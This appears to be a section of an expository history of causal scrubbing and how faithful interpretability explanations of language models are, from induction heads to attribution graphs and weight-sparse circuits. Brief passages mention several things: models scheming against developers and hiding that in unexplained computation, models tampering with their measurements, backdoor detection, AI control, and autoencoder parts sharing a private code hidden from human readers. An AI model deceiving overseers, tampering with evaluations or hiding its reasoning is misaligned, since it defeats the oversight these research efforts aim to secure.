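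The right-hand column shows the results of testing each claim separately. A researcher who instead starts from the full hypothesis and repairs one claim at a time will see the smaller gains first and may conclude that a repair hardly matters. Because the effects of the faults multiply, their logarithms add, and on a log scale the queries account for about two thirds of the shortfall.

In the parenthesis account, by contrast, the faults together reduced performance more than if their effects had been independent, probably because the network is confident enough to withstand one fault but not two.

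There is no general rule for language models either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied features found in Qwen-2.5-7B by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper split the contributions of 50 features into two perpendicular parts. Removing one part raised the loss by 4.43 nats and removing the other raised it by 1.98, but removing both raised it by 5.65, less than the 6.41 the separate increases add up to.

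Testing claims one at a time can't replace testing them together. Shlegeris later described causal scrubbing's core contribution as a single number for the whole explanation, and he saw no way to get that number without making every replacement at once.

### "Good enough" or "basically useless"

When the group began its experiments in late 2022, Shlegeris thought he knew how to interpret that number, and he took the results to mean that the explanations were seriously incomplete. In a 2023 comment on the method's announcement, he called this confidence his biggest regret about the research. He could not say whether the scores he had seen, such as 20% and 50%, meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing.

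He thought existing explanations might be "good enough" for making AI systems safe, or so incomplete as to be "basically useless" for that purpose. If the tests had returned something like 95%, he would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct. But the meaning of 95% depends on the baseline. For the parenthesis checker, it is a loss of 0.22 if the baseline is shuffled labels and 0.03 if the baseline is a constant guess. Experiment 1b came close to the first figure, but its loss was ten times the second.

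Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Researchers would still use the causal scrubbing score to search for better explanations. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text, because that is easy to measure, but judge them by whether they can write and answer questions. The comparison assumes that explanations with higher scores are usually more useful, which the experiments had not tested.

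When the method first came out, Nanda worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a legitimate circuit. In the dialogue a year later, he argued that an explanation could be useful if it captured the gist of a mechanism. He expected models to consist largely of boring heuristics that interact in messy ways, so he would have been notably less optimistic about the field if explanations had to account for 99% of performance.

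Shlegeris and Nanda were partly answering different questions. An account that scores 35% may satisfy someone who wants to know roughly what an induction head does, but ruling out dangerous behaviour requires knowing what accounts for the other 65%. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half contained a different algorithm.

### Converting loss into model size

A percentage would be easier to interpret if researchers could say which ordinary model performs as well as the scrubbed one. Lawrence Chan gave an example in a review of the name-completion work. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10 nats, the model has a loss of 2.1, and the model with only the explained parts intact has a loss of 2.6. The explanation recovers (10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1), or 93.7%, of the model's improvement over random guessing. But a loss of 2.6 might be typical of a model a hundred or a thousand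 times smaller. If the smaller model lacks the ability researchers want to understand, a score of 93.7% is little evidence that they have explained it.

Chan's figures can be extended to other scores by assuming that the loss rises by the same amount with every tenfold cut in size:

| Loss recovered | Loss | Size of an ordinary model with that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 93.7% | 2.60 | 0.1% to 1% of the original |
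| 95% | 2.50 | 0.4% to 3% |
| 98% | 2.26 | 11% to 23% |
| 99% | 2.18 | 34% to 48% |
| 99.9% | 2.11 | 90% to 93% |

Nearly all the differences between large models fall within the last few points of such a scale. In the dialogue, Greenblatt made the same argument about GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. He estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of its performance, measured from a baseline that predicts each token from simple frequencies, would reduce the model to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation scoring 90% might cover only things that much weaker models can also do. He therefore wanted about 99% for large models, though he called this a rough calculation. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that interpretability researchers don't reach 99% with meaningfully sparse explanations, even for single behaviours.

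Nanda asked whether it would be better to measure what share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation recovers. The answer was that this only rescales the same number and leaves open how high it needs to be. His stronger objection was that GPT-4 probably gets certain crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere. If so, an average loss can't show whether an explanation includes those abilities, and researchers would need to test the explanation on the tasks where the two models differ most.

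Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the conversion in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and measured the loss. They calculated that training an ordinary language model to the same loss would take 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4. On the usual scale, where 0% is the loss after setting the layer's activations to zero, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%.

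Gao and colleagues explained that zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score well. Their result also shows how demanding a full explanation would be, since they replaced the activations at only one layer of GPT-4. The autoencoder identified which features were active, but not how the model computes or uses them.

The conversion works only when researchers can compare a model with a series of similar models trained with different amounts of computation. As Greenblatt noted, extra computation brings diminishing returns, so a given shortfall corresponds to a smaller fraction of training computation for a small model than for a large one. The 35% for the two-layer induction model is therefore not comparable with 35% for a model like GPT-4.

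The older scale remains common. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both measure loss recovered relative to a baseline with a layer set to zero. *SAEBench* treats the trade-off between this score and the number of active features as necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the loss recovered fell only from 96.7% to 91.9% across autoencoders with progressively fewer active features, while a measure of whether general features still respond when more specific ones are available fell from 0.63 to 0.29.

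A scrubbed model that matches a smaller model's loss doesn't necessarily match its abilities, although loss is a fairly good guide to ability among ordinary models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training. On most tasks, the models' results followed one curve when plotted against loss, but not when plotted against training computation.

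Models trained in different ways can break this pattern. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) trained transformers on artificial languages and found that larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. One model with 235 million parameters, trained with adversarial examples, had almost the same loss as a normally trained model of that size, but on one task it did worse than a normal model with 9 million parameters. *Nexus* (2026) explains mathematically why two models can reach the same loss by different routes and end up with different abilities. A scrubbed model differs from an ordinarily trained model more than any of these do. It may keep some of GPT-4's rare abilities and make mistakes that a small model would not, so a figure such as 10% of the computation describes only its average loss.

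Another option is to skip the baseline and report the share of inputs on which the network's answer changes after a replacement, as *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* does. In a transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, replacing one component's activations with values computed from the explanation changed the answer on about 1.3% of inputs. The same measure can be applied to the parenthesis checker, where scrubbing changed about 9% of answers in experiment 1b and 18% in experiment 4.

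Such a figure is easy to understand, but it depends on how researchers make the replacement. In the logic experiment, the procedure that turned the explanation's values back into activations also amplified them. Without the amplification, the answer changed on 24.9% of inputs, although the explanation was the same.

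## Why the explanations had looked more complete

Before causal scrubbing, the explanations of these circuits seemed much more complete than scores of 35%, 50% or 72% suggest. This was partly because an incomplete explanation can do well on any of the older checks. For induction heads, the way people retold the original findings also contributed.

### What the induction papers claimed

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that their earlier work had given "a near-complete account" of how attention-only models with one or two layers function. That work, a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, most of them the same people, was worded more cautiously. It compared the researchers' understanding of a one-layer model to reading the weights of a giant linear regression or querying a large database. They saw no mystery left in the algorithm, but far too much detail for anyone to hold in their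 head. An account can be nearly complete in the sense that researchers can read off everything a network does, and still include no short description of any one head.

Neither paper claimed a complete mechanism for large models. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. Much of the evidence for large models was that induction heads formed during the same short stretch early in training in which in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The researchers pointed out that other combinations of heads might also form then, and might account for more of the in-context learning in a big enough model. They also noted that the 2021 paper had reverse-engineered only one induction head.

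Other people then combined the claims of the two papers. According to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, introductions to the subject often describe the two-layer mechanism and then say how important "induction heads" are, although the claim about importance covers heads that researchers had identified only by their behaviour, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research concluded from the scrubbing results that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed".

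One of the 2021 paper's authors objected to the use of those results against the paper, saying that the group had always thought induction heads could match more than one token. The group had picked the two-layer model because it seemed the simplest example of heads working together, not a typical one. The paper's wording supports this account. But the author conceded that the group had misunderstood the heads in that model because the software bug hid some of the heads' inputs.

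The bug made the simple account look better than it was. To find out which first-layer heads feed an induction head, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices through which one head writes and the other reads, then measured the size of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). To save time, their code changed the order of multiplication. This is harmless for some quantities, such as the trace, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal, but it can change the size. For example, take

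A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. AB contains only zeros, so its size is 0. BA contains a 1, so its size is 1. Both have a trace of 0. The reordered product happened to respond strongly to the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, and it filtered out other kinds of link. The diagram therefore showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads, exactly as the simple account predicted.

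### One attention pattern, several mechanisms

Researchers usually recognise an induction head by where it attends, but different mechanisms can make a head attend to the same place. Olsson and colleagues had seen evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. Suppose "D" is at position 12, "urs" is at position 13, and "D" appears again at position 40. In the standard mechanism, the head finds position 13 because the key there records that the preceding token was "D". In the second, which they called pointer arithmetic, an earlier head attends from the new "D" to the old one and copies its position, 12. The induction head shifts this forward by one and attends to position 13. The induction head's attention pattern is the same in both cases, but its query carries a token in the standard mechanism and a position in pointer arithmetic.

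Redwood chose heads 1.5 and 1.6 from their attention patterns on a text that repeats the name "Dursley", and these patterns had the same ambiguity. From a later "urs", a head attends to "ley" whether it compares only the current token or the last three. The pattern fitted the simple account of the queries, although this account recovered only 51% when the researchers tested it.

Scores based on attention have a similar weakness, even when combined with a measure of the head's effect on the output. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by two scores on repeated random tokens, one for attending to the right token and one for raising that token's logit. *Some common confusion about induction heads* lists four heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit that are in the top 10% on both scores. Two are induction heads in that circuit, and the other two are name movers, which do a different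 job.

An intervention can distinguish heads that look alike. The experiments in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* copied a head's output into a new text and recorded which tokens became more likely. If only the next token of the copied word became more likely ("urs" after "D"), the head was copying token by token. If the token after that ("ley") also became more likely, the head was probably copying the whole word.

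### Texts and averages that hide variation

*Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may fall back on induction on random tokens, where repetition is one of the few useful clues left. The standard test for induction heads can also miss heads that rely on distant text. During Redwood's winter programme, researchers replaced the distant part of a head's input with text from an unrelated document and measured how much the model's loss rose. Some heads in GPT-2 small relied heavily on the distant text but scored low on the standard test, and nobody yet knew what they were doing.

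Simple examples also don't show what a head does when the same token has had different successors in the context. If "York" has followed "New" every time, the prediction is the same whichever earlier occurrence a head uses. Saanum (2025) found that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B differ when the successors vary. Some favor the most recent successor, some favor the first, and some take account of the tokens that came before. If a text contains "New York" and then "New Jersey", at the next "New" the first kind would copy "Jersey" and the second "York", though all of these heads fit the usual description.

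The author who objected to the criticism of the 2021 paper had been misled by a narrow dataset in another project. Early on at Anthropic, this researcher studied arithmetic in language models using only arithmetic expressions, and quickly found interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations. These explanations failed on the full range of training text, where all the components that had seemed to do arithmetic were doing other things, often as their main function. The investigation was casual, but it left the researcher far more worried about explanations that hold only on narrow data than about incomplete ones.

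Averaging over many texts removes the risk of an unlucky example, but it can erase the pattern. Suppose head 0.2 in Redwood's induction model, which attends to copies of the current token, splits its attention equally among three copies in a text of 300 tokens, one of them at the current position. If the other two are equally likely to be anywhere else, the average over many texts gives 33% to the current position and about 0.2% to every other position. The head then appears to attend to the current token and spread the rest of its attention evenly. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* shows roughly this average pattern for the head, with some extra weight on the beginning-of-text marker.

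### What ablations held fixed

Removing a component can show that a network needs it, but not that the network needs nothing else. For induction heads, a further problem was that the main ablations kept the attention patterns fixed. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether information that passes through two heads in a row matters to the output. They did not have to trace every path, because a short procedure gave the total:

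1. Run the model and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns, but add zeros to the residual stream instead of the heads' outputs. Record what each head would have added. The resulting loss shows how well the model does with no heads at all.
3. Run it again, adding the outputs recorded in step 2. These contain only information that has passed through a single head, so the drop in loss measures the contribution of single heads.
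4. Repeat, adding the outputs recorded in step 3. The further drop measures the contribution of pairs of heads.

Pairs of heads contributed little, but the researchers warned that this result does not measure how one head affects where another attends, because the older procedure froze the attention patterns. Causal scrubbing later supported them on the part they had measured, since the simple account was most accurate about values. Its larger errors were about queries and keys, which determine the attention patterns.

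Olsson and colleagues made the same choice in the main results of their 2022 study. They zeroed one head at a time but kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed. If someone removes a previous-token head this way, the induction head still attends to the right place, because its pattern no longer depends on its inputs. This method is reasonable for measuring how much in-context learning an induction head provides, but it can't show which other heads the induction head depends on for its attention. An appendix covers ablations that let the patterns change.

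Another of their experiments showed how little machinery induction requires. They altered transformers so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

new key = s × own key + (1 − s) × previous key

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. When s is 0.3, for instance, a key consists mostly of information about the preceding token, so the head doesn't need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely do, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. This is good evidence that matching on the previous token is enough to produce the improvement, but it doesn't rule out that ordinary training also produces other mechanisms that contribute to it.

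The problem also arises with MLPs. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris. Researchers may correctly show that this MLP affects the answer and still be unable to tell whether it is sufficient or one of several mechanisms that produce the answer together.

### 99% for one head

A test by Redwood Research's own staff illustrates how well a claim can do by itself. Adam Scherlis described it in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, nine months before the causal scrubbing posts. The researchers studied two-layer attention-only transformers, replaced one head's attention scores with idealised ones, and compared the damage with that from removing the head:

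| Head | Idealised attention | Share of the loss difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Always the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head | The first token, and exact matches of one token | about 65% |
| Induction head | The same, plus matches of two tokens | about 75% |

The test that gave 99% checked only whether the head attends to the previous token closely enough for a network that otherwise runs normally. The other first-layer heads still fed the induction head, so the test could not show whether the induction head used them. When causal scrubbing cut off those heads as well, the claim about the keys recovered only 79%. The baselines differ, so the two percentages can't be compared exactly. But a description of one head can be almost perfect while the description of what the next head reads is badly incomplete.

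Testing claims separately makes an explanation look more complete than it is, and the overstatement grows with the number of claims. If the scores multiply, as they roughly did for induction, an explanation with ten claims that each recover 90% when tested separately will recover 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, as a whole.

### Stand-ins for the real feature

Many checks measure something that usually accompanies the property of interest. To test whether a head copies the tokens it attends to, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of the matrix that gives each attended token's effect on every logit. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix multiplies some combination of tokens by a positive number, so the combination raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying, and all the induction heads in the two-layer model scored near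 the maximum for both copying and matching tokens.

The measure can be wrong about individual tokens. Take a vocabulary of two:

| | "mat" attended to | "sofa" attended to |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of "mat" | +4 | +3 |
| Change in the logit of "sofa" | −2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 2, both positive, so it looks like a copying matrix. But when the head attends to "sofa", it lowers the logit of "sofa" and raises that of "mat". Elhage and colleagues knew such cases exist, and they called the eigenvalues strong evidence but did not treat them as proof. They also asked whether their test was circular, since they had chosen the induction heads by the strength of their link to an earlier head and then tested that same link. They answered that a strong link could as easily have had negative eigenvalues.

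Causal scrubbing is also vulnerable to stand-ins, as the high score of the plain count test on the parenthesis checker demonstrated.

Ablation has a version of the same problem when the replacement value still contains the answer, as the averages did in the early draft of the name-completion work. Adding random noise can also leave the answer intact. Redwood Research made this criticism of causal tracing, a method that corrupts activations with noise and that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts. If a component outputs 100 for "yes" and −100 for "no", adding noise with a typical size of 3 leaves the answer easy to read.

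### What specialists already knew

People close to the work were less surprised than the published accounts might suggest. Some researchers who worked on the 2022 induction paper guessed roughly the right score in advance. Scherlis's comment giving the 65% figure had been public since March 2022, on the same page as the phrase "near-complete". For the parenthesis checker, inspection had revealed a bad fit before anyone ran causal scrubbing, but not how much it reduced performance.

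An incomplete explanation can still be the best short one available. *Some common confusion about induction heads* says that if someone had to choose one path each for the queries, keys and values, the standard choice would probably recover more loss than any other. Its author was unsure whether the standard account was mostly true but missing details, or described only a small part of what the heads do.

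The 2021 paper's author who had defended it leaned towards the view that the description was missing details, and gave an example from vision. Suppose a neuron seems to detect golden retrievers but turns out to detect floppy ears on several breeds. The neuron still does one thing, and the first description was imprecise. On this view, matching three tokens instead of one refines the description of an induction head without adding a second function. Even the parroting that Redwood's researchers later found in head 1.5 could fit, since the 2021 paper had introduced induction heads as a special kind of copying head. But the main evidence that induction heads mostly do induction came from this author informally looking at their behaviour on many random texts. That is better than looking at chosen examples, but it does not measure how much of a head's effect the description leaves out.

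### Plausible descriptions in later work

Newer methods produce explanations more easily, so it is more important to test whether the explanations are true. In one control, flexible translations matched the name-completion algorithm even to language models with random weights, so a perfect match alone is not evidence that a model learned the algorithm.

The risk is greatest when the explanation is in fluent English. A natural language autoencoder has one part that describes an activation in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" can sound right, and seem to be confirmed by an accurate reconstruction, yet misrepresent what the model is doing. It also notes that the two parts could end up sharing a private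 code, in which ordinary words stand for directions in the activations, so that reconstruction works perfectly and a human reader learns nothing.

The paper recommends testing an explanation with a check it could fail. If the model really is about to soften bad news, altering that internal state should change what it writes in a predictable way, and researchers can test some of those predictions by intervening on the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives similar advice to scientists who study models to learn about another field, such as biology. They should treat a mechanism they find inside a model as a hypothesis about the outside world and test it there independently.

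Researchers have not settled on such checks for explanations in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists several as unsolved, including validation that doesn't depend on a researcher's intuition, stress tests that reliably expose illusory explanations, and evaluations that report average and worst cases as well as best cases.

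## What researchers concluded and did next

In January 2024, Buck Shlegeris reviewed causal scrubbing on LessWrong, the forum where Redwood Research had presented it a year earlier. He wrote that the project's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which had led Redwood to give up the research within a few months. He was glad Redwood had given it up and wished the group had never tried to produce faithful explanations.

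### How Redwood Research left interpretability

Shlegeris and Greenblatt said in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026) that in late 2022 the group thought it had good explanations of several behaviours, and that the low scores shook their confidence. Greenblatt's own research, mostly unpublished, gave him similar doubts. He had studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He rewrote each model's calculation as a sum, in which first-order terms give the effect of each word by itself and higher-order terms give further adjustments. He then read enormous amounts of web text to work out what each term did.

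Greenblatt found many small heuristics, some of which partly cancelled others. For example, a model might pay more attention to a capitalised word, and another term would subtract some of that effect. He could not find an easy way to write the heuristics down, or to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model. He had studied the choice between "is" and "was" because it accounts for a relatively large part of the loss. He thought other researchers tended to pick behaviours that were easy to explain, and to treat one confirmed mechanism as the whole explanation.

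In December 2022, during a week's break in Redwood's winter programme, Shlegeris wondered whether interpretability was worth the effort. The group also listed problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model. For most of these problems, the best first project did not involve explanations that a human could understand.

In 2023 the group looked for tasks on which methods that use a model's internals would beat methods that use only its inputs and outputs. One was detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Simple baselines did better than the complicated methods the researchers tried, some of which were inspired by causal scrubbing. Simple methods also worked best on the next project, a benchmark for catching models that tamper with the measurements used to judge them. Later that year the group turned to AI control, which aims to prevent an AI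 system from causing a catastrophe even if it is working against its developers.

In the 2024 review, Shlegeris no longer recommended using the causal scrubbing score to search for explanations. He proposed judging any technique that uses a model's internals by its performance on practical tasks, such as detecting tampering. He said few people had built on causal scrubbing because it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and Redwood had not persuaded many researchers that a low score means an explanation is wrong in an important way.

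Lawrence Chan agreed with much of this but replied that there had been follow-ups. He had applied his own version of the test to the published explanation of networks that do modular addition, and the explanation held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Shlegeris accepted that there had been some uses. At one point LessWrong's tag page for causal scrubbing listed seven posts, including the four in Redwood's original series.

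### From "incomplete" to "infeasible"

In the review, Shlegeris also went beyond the test results, writing that he believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model and that interpretability research would not be able to produce one. He therefore no longer thought it very important to measure faithfulness.

A comparison with biology on the podcast gives a reason to expect this. Proteins are a useful unit for understanding a cell because the parts of a protein are attached, and so interact with each other far more than with anything else. Shlegeris doubted that neural networks have anything similar, since nothing in their design sorts activations into groups that interact mostly within themselves. If he is right, any description above the level of the raw arithmetic would lose a lot of information.

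In the dialogue that Greenblatt and colleagues published in December 2023, Neel Nanda was more hopeful. He argued that models could have been an incomprehensible mess, but researchers keep finding recognisable parts, such as induction heads and a neuron that responds to French text. The Redwood side replied that induction heads do not exist, if the term means heads that are well explained as doing induction. They estimated that strict induction would account for 10% to 20% of what such a head contributes. They had a similar doubt about the French neuron, because a model can contain several neurons that respond to French, and these can't all be doing the same job. If researchers subtracted "this text is French" from one neuron's activity, the remainder might hold much of what the model uses that neuron for.

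Nanda also suggested that the mess might come from superposition, in which a network packs more features into its neurons and heads than it can keep separate. If so, better tools could recover cleaner units. The Redwood researchers called this argument coherent, but pointed out that it needs its own evidence and that anyone making it can no longer treat existing results as encouraging.

New tools may not find the right units either. In the comments on the dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq described a hypothetical model that draws animals using fifty variables, such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each is rare and distinctive in the data, even though the part of the model that draws never uses the concept of a giraffe. Sam Marks replied that he and his collaborators had trained autoencoders on a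 small language model with randomised weights and got mostly meaningless features. That suggests that good features don't come from the data alone. Even with a trained model, though, an autoencoder could find a giraffe feature that the model doesn't use for drawing.

The scrubbing scores show that particular explanations failed, not that faithful explanations are infeasible, and the account of induction heads improved greatly once the researchers revised it. Greenblatt's work on "is" and "was" is better evidence of infeasibility, because he chose the behaviour for its importance. But he studied only small models, and he said the results might not fully transfer to larger ones. Shlegeris's conclusion is a forecast, and it may well be right for ordinary language models. Researchers who settle for partial explanations still need to know how much they have left out. Greenblatt complained that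 people often ignore what fraction of an effect their mechanism accounts for.

The value of a partial explanation depends on its purpose. Researchers at Redwood doubted that interpretability could ever give strong evidence that a model is not scheming against its developers. The scheming could be in the unexplained parts, and even a complete explanation might be a huge program whose parts interact in unforeseen ways. They thought interpretability was unlikely to lower the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, which would turn a 20% chance into about 2.4%. Finding evidence that a model is scheming could be much easier, since one convincing example might be enough.

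The participants also discussed a harder test for partial explanations. A circuit would have to preserve 80% of a large model's advantage over a small one on a task that only the large model can do, while everything outside the circuit was resampled. Nanda was interested but not very optimistic, and the Redwood side expected the attempt to fail. By the end, the participants still did not agree on the main claims or on what would settle them.

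### Automatic search

While Redwood was leaving the field, other researchers automated part of Redwood's work. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues, including Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped create causal scrubbing, introduced ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). It goes through the connections in a network, replaces the activation passing along each one, and deletes the connection if a measure of performance changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit.

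The threshold applies to each deletion separately, so small losses can add up. If the threshold is 0.05, twenty deletions that each cause a loss of 0.04 would cause a total loss of 0.8. The result is also only a list of connections and does not describe what they carry. Nanda and the Redwood side agreed that such a list is not an explanation until researchers say what its parts mean.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. The paper also proposes comparing every intervention with a random disturbance of the same size at the same place, a control similar in spirit to Redwood's random-string test of head 0.0.

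Automatic searches also create statistical problems because they try many candidates and keep the best, whose score is partly luck. Asiaee proposes confidence bounds that remain valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop. Causal scrubbing scores would benefit from such bounds, since researchers rerun the test as they revise a hypothesis. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest drawing conclusions from many circuits at once.

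### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Anthropic's attribution graphs show the unexplained part of a computation alongside the explained part. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers built them for an 18-layer language model. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they replaced the MLPs with this network, the resulting replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

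To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. They fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run, and they add an error term wherever the transcoder is wrong:

error = real MLP output − transcoder's output

The graph shows how much each feature, input token and error term contributes to later features and to the prediction. If a logit of 4.1 gets 3.0 from features, 0.3 from tokens and 0.8 from error terms, about a fifth of it is unexplained. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* draws such graphs for other models and includes the error terms as nodes.

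Redwood had also split MLP outputs into an approximation and an error term, but it replaced the error term with one from another input. An attribution graph keeps the error term from the current prompt, so the corrected model matches the original however bad the transcoder is, and the match is not evidence for the explanation.

The evidence comes from the size of the error terms and from experiments that change a feature and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts. Those experiments can show that a feature matters, but they don't show that the features in the graph are sufficient, because the rest of the network keeps running. The 50% agreement of the uncorrected replacement model is closer to a test of sufficiency, but it is still lenient because it counts only the top choice and lets the transcoder use all its features, while a readable graph shows only some of them.

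Fixing the attention patterns also doesn't explain why heads attend where they do. The older ablations of induction heads had the same gap.

In a companion paper, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. The figure is based on their own judgement of whether they had learned something, so it can't be compared with a share of loss recovered. Even so, researchers don't usually publish how often their method fails.

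### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Researchers at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method of explaining it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

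They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else fixed at its average value over the training data. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. Guessing evenly between the two options would give a loss of 0.69.

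Unlike causal scrubbing, this test fixes the loss and measures the size of the circuit. Circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The researchers also removed only the circuit from the network, which severely damaged performance on the task.

The pruned circuits were often too confident or not confident enough, so the researchers rescaled and shifted the circuits' logits before measuring the loss. This adjustment helped produce the 0.15 figure. One of Redwood's researchers had suggested a similar correction for the parenthesis checker, but Gao and colleagues were unsure whether it was justified in general.

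#### Counting brackets

One task has much in common with the parenthesis checker. The model has to close a list in Python with "]" if the list is flat, or with "]]" if it is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues traced the circuit by hand:

1. The embedding of each opening bracket switches on a detector.
2. An attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream as a measure of depth.
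3. A head in a later layer uses that measure as its query and responds only if it is large enough, in which case the model predicts "]]".

Like head 0.0 in the parenthesis checker, the first of these heads computes an average instead of a count. The same number of opening brackets therefore gives a smaller value in a longer text. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2. In a text of 40 tokens, two give only 0.05, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one.

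The researchers predicted that long nested lists would make the sparse model wrongly answer "]". This happened even when they used the whole network instead of the circuit, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list also made the sparse model answer "]]". Shlegeris had proposed this kind of practical test in 2023. The scores for the parenthesis and induction explanations did not depend on passing one.

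Predicting a mistake doesn't require a complete explanation, however. To keep the description short, Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that seemed redundant, and strengthened two of the remaining signals to compensate. They tested such simplifications on ordinary code by comparing the damage with that from zeroing the component:

| Simplification | Rise in loss (nats per token) | Rise if zeroed | Share recovered |
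|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket task: an attention layer's contribution becomes a linear function of an earlier layer's | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 82% |
| Bracket task: the last MLP becomes a linear function | 0.000058 | 0.000269 | 78% |
| Quotation-mark task: the head's query becomes a constant | 0.000026 | 0.000147 | 82% |

The last column follows from the other two. The increases are tiny compared with the model's total loss, so Gao and colleagues reasonably treated them as small. But on a scale like Redwood's, each simplification leaves about a fifth of the component's effect unexplained.

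#### How far they fall short of scrubbing

Gao and colleagues wrote that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that full confidence will require some variant of the method.

To make equivalent activations interchangeable, researchers restricted each node in a circuit to two values, so that its exact strength wouldn't matter. This often worked, but the results were noisy. Some nodes can't be reduced to two values. One in the bracket circuit, for example, has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside one list and inside two.

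They also replaced the irrelevant parts with averages instead of values from other inputs (resampling), a test that circuits had found much harder to pass in early trials. They argued that an unnatural value should hurt a circuit more often than help it, so averages are unlikely to make a circuit look too good. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small casts doubt on this, since it scored far higher with averages than with resampling. Removing the circuit to show that it is needed doesn't settle the matter, because that doesn't test the excluded parts.

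Their argument against the paired prompts that many circuit searches use is stronger. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them never disturbs the name. A search based on these swaps would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name to where the model needs it. Replacing activations with their averages over all the training data removes the name, so the search has to include that part.

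Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of a single quotation mark rose sharply. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

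*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers can individually describe the meaning of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, which is not true of ordinary models. These results suggest that how hard a network is to explain depends partly on how it was trained. Shlegeris's forecast about ordinary models could still be correct.

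### Stricter tests and lower expectations

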